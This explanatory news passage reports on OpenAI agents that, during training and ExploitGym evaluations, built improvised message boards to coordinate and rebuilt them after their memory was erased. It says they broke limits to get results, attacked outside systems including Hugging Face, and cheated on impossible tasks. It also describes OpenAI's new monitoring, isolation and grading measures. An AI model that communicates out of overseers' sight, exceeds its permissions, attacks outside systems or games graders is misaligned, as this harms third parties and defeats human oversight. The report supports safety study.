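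OpenAI found that the more its agents were allowed to reason, the more likely they were to use the message board. It had let some of them reason far more than its public products allow. This fits the prediction that agents with longer horizons are harder to control. A simpler explanation is that an agent that works for longer has more chances to find a gap in its restrictions. OpenAI's figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

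OpenAI also unintentionally showed that erasing the agents' shared memory did not stop them from leaving messages for each other. They had been doing this since May, during training. On 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the system they were using, which erased the messages. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board. OpenAI thinks training had reinforced the habit, which would mean it was stored in the weights. The agents also faced the same kind of impossible exercises as before, which may have led them to the same idea again. In either case, they were using the messages to get help, not to pursue a separate goal.

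The attack was an outlier in size but not in the behaviour behind it, since OpenAI's long-running model had also broken limits to get a result, without hundreds of other agents to encourage it. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. METR's risk report covering February and March drew on incidents disclosed by companies including Anthropic and Meta, and METR notes that other companies' agents have also been reported to use improvised message boards.

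### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It is isolating its test environments more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. It now also requires automated monitoring of capable models' chains of thought whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

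OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after learning what had happened. The way staff responded to what they noticed was also a problem. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using the message board in late May. According to OpenAI, staff also linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym evaluation on 27 June and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

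OpenAI is also using more graders that check how an agent completed a task and reward it for identifying a faulty task, asking for clarification or stopping. It is training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. These changes address the causes that OpenAI identified, but they depend on the graders catching the cheating.

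In a separate experiment, OpenAI gave models the standing instructions and surrounding software from its products. Their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym exercises fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the agents' circumstances, rather than on a fixed desire for access that they would pursue in any task. The experiment doesn't show how the same models would behave after several days on an impossible task, with other agents urging them to continue.
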